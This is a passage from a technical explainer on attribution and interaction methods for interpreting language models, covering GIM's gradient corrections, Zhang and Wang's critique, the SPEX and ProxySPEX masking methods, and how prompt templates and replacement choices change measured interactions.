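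Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's predictions unchanged but alters the backward pass in three places.

- In attention, it recomputes the weights after dividing all scores by a temperature of 2, which makes them more equal. If the weights in the example are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the formula gives 0.005 for the first score. With the flatter weights of 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, it gives 0.031. Even after halving this to account for the temperature, the gradient is three times as large as before.
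- In layer normalization, which rescales each sum of contributions to a standard size, GIM treats the scaling factor as fixed. Otherwise, removing one contribution would amplify the rest and hide part of the loss.
- Where the network multiplies two quantities, GIM halves the gradient. Suppose an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give 12 and by 5 to give 15, and the network forms the product, 180. Gradient times input gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, the same double counting as for x₁x₂ at (1,1). Halving it gives the right answer.

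Each adjustment is a rough approximation. Halving the gradient makes it wrong if a component affects only one of the two factors in a product, because the original gradient was correct. Raising the temperature is based on the assumption that a change affects all the redundant positions together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and say it may fail for some inputs and models.

Self-repair occurred in every input examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The counts depend on the cutoffs for deciding whether a weight is large and whether two gradients are similar.

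### How much the correction helps

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can identify a circuit, the small part of a model that performs a given task. The benchmark keeps the connections that the method ranks highest, replaces the activations of the rest with those from another text, and measures how well the model then does the task. GIM's performance ratio averages 2.13 across tasks and models, compared with 1.56 for the best other method with complete results, 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching of connections and 0.27 for a random ranking.

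On two tasks with Qwen-2.5, GIM also beat a ranking based on actually patching each connection, by 2.02 to 1.21 and by 2.47 to 0.85. This supports the claim that measuring each connection's effect separately, even exactly, can miss important parts of a circuit. On GPT-2, however, exact patching scored slightly higher, at 2.30 to GIM's 2.24.

A ratio above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out components that work against that answer. GIM performs about as well as the best competing method on a second measure, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model. GIM's advantage may therefore come from separating helpful components from harmful ones.

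Edin and colleagues also removed each change in turn while using GIM to score the words of a text. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction worsens when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it worsens when only those words are kept. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets and five models.

| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
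|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without fixed layer normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The correction for self-repair contributes least. Most of the improvement comes from preventing double counting and keeping layer normalization fixed, two ideas that Edin and colleagues took from earlier work. Self-repair may matter more for circuits than for words, but they did not repeat the comparison for circuits.

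*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) judged GIM by a different standard, the measured effect of patching one attention head at a time. By this standard, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. When GPT-2 had to work out which of two people receives an object, the average error for the five most important heads was 18% of the range of measured effects with plain attribution patching and 55% with GIM. The difference in standards explains at least part of the conflict with Edin and colleagues' results. They designed GIM to give a redundant component more credit than its separate effect, and a test based on separate effects counts that extra credit as error.

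Zhang and Wang's correction adds a second-derivative term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in a head's activation and H is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation. This is usually the largest missing term, and computing it takes one additional backward pass. On the GPT-2 task, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five small steps reduced the error to 3%. On the same task with Pythia-410M, applying the correction in one large step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while using five small steps lowered it to 18%.

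They also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. Correcting only one component, such as by recomputing its attention weights, therefore leaves most of the error in place. Predicting the effect of changing two heads together would require an extra term for each pair, computed from the mixed second derivatives between them. Zhang and Wang omit these terms because there are too many pairs.

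### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Instead of correcting the gradient, one can run the model on many copies of a text with different words missing and fit a formula to the outputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this for texts with up to about 1,000 inputs, which can be words, sentences or whole documents. The formula is a sum of products like those in the earlier examples with values of −1 and 1. For two words it is

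output = c₀ + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + c₁₂e₁e₂,

where each e shows whether its word is present. The coefficient c₁₂ is a quarter of the four-point difference.

A text of 100 words has 79 million combinations of two to five words, so fitting every coefficient is impossible. SPEX assumes that only a few are large. It chooses the masks so that the outputs give sums of coefficients, each over a different group of combinations. If a group contains only one large coefficient, shifting the masks in a planned way flips the sum's sign in a pattern that identifies the words involved. This decoding step comes from error-correcting codes, which are used to recover messages from noisy signals.

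Kang and colleagues judged the formula by how well it predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks. Across three datasets, its predictions were about 20% more accurate than those of methods that score each input separately. This is a stronger test than removing only the top-ranked inputs, because the new masks remove many words together, which reveals interactions as well as main effects.

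In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods without interactions assign "never" and "fails" separate positive effects, while SPEX identifies them as a pair. Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

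The drawback is the number of runs, about 20,000 for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this to about a tenth by also assuming that when a set of inputs has a large interaction, smaller subsets of those inputs usually have large interactions or main effects too. They checked this on formulas fitted with SPEX, which does not make the assumption. They used 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they dropped one input from a top interaction, the remaining combination was also a top interaction more than 80% of the time.

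ProxySPEX trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's outputs from the masks, then converts the trees into the same kind of formula. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve its accuracy. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and reading passages of 256 to 512 words, on questions with 64 to 128 sentences of background, and on captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. Its formulas were 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear model without interactions.

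Decision trees grow by adding one useful input at a time, so ProxySPEX, like AutoCross, does worse on interactions whose parts have no effect by themselves. SPEX does not have this weakness, but it can fail if many interactions are of similar size.

Both methods need only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so they work on models that a company keeps private, and flat regions and the kinks of ReLU don't affect them. They can also detect redundancy without a special correction. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, as one would expect if either part alone is enough to recognize the dog.

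Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads. They switched off random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered questions about American history, then used the fitted formula to decide which heads to remove permanently. The reduced model answered more questions correctly than one whose heads were chosen with a linear formula. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers than in earlier ones.

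### Dependence on the replacement and the prompt

The results of all these methods depend on what replaces a missing input. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of 1, "bad" −2, "not" −0.5 and a blank text 0. The four-point difference is 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5. Replacing "not" with "very" and "bad" with "good", instead of deleting them, changes the other three texts to "very bad", "not good" and "very good". If these score −3, −2 and 3, the difference is 1 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 9. The two results compare "not bad" with different texts, so neither is the true size of the interaction. Integrated Hessians has the same problem with its choice of baseline, and patching has it with its choice of second text.

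The measured interaction between words also depends on the other words in the text. ProxySPEX removes each word with a probability of one half, so its coefficients describe the model's average behaviour on texts missing about half their words. If three words work only together, averaging over the masks halves the four-point difference for any two of them. A phrase that needs all ten of its words stays intact in only one of 1,024 copies on average, so the formula is likely to miss it.

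Small changes to the surrounding prompt can alter the measured interactions. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, masked inputs to measure interactions in 50 open language models. They kept the words of multiple-choice questions the same and changed only the template around them, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

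When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and at most 7% kept their sign and approximate size. In the case studies, even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of them reversed sign, more than doubled in size or shrank by more than half.

Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in how the models reach their answers, and report that interactions among many words are the least stable. Part of that pattern may come from the arithmetic, because an interaction among four words, in its basic form, adds and subtracts 16 outputs. If a new template shifts each output by an independent random amount, the typical error in the result is four times that of a single output. Kang and colleagues chose a different formula for SPEX partly because sums of this kind amplify noise. Repeating the calculation with several templates would show which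 interactions persist when only the wording around the question changes, and averaging the results would reduce these errors.
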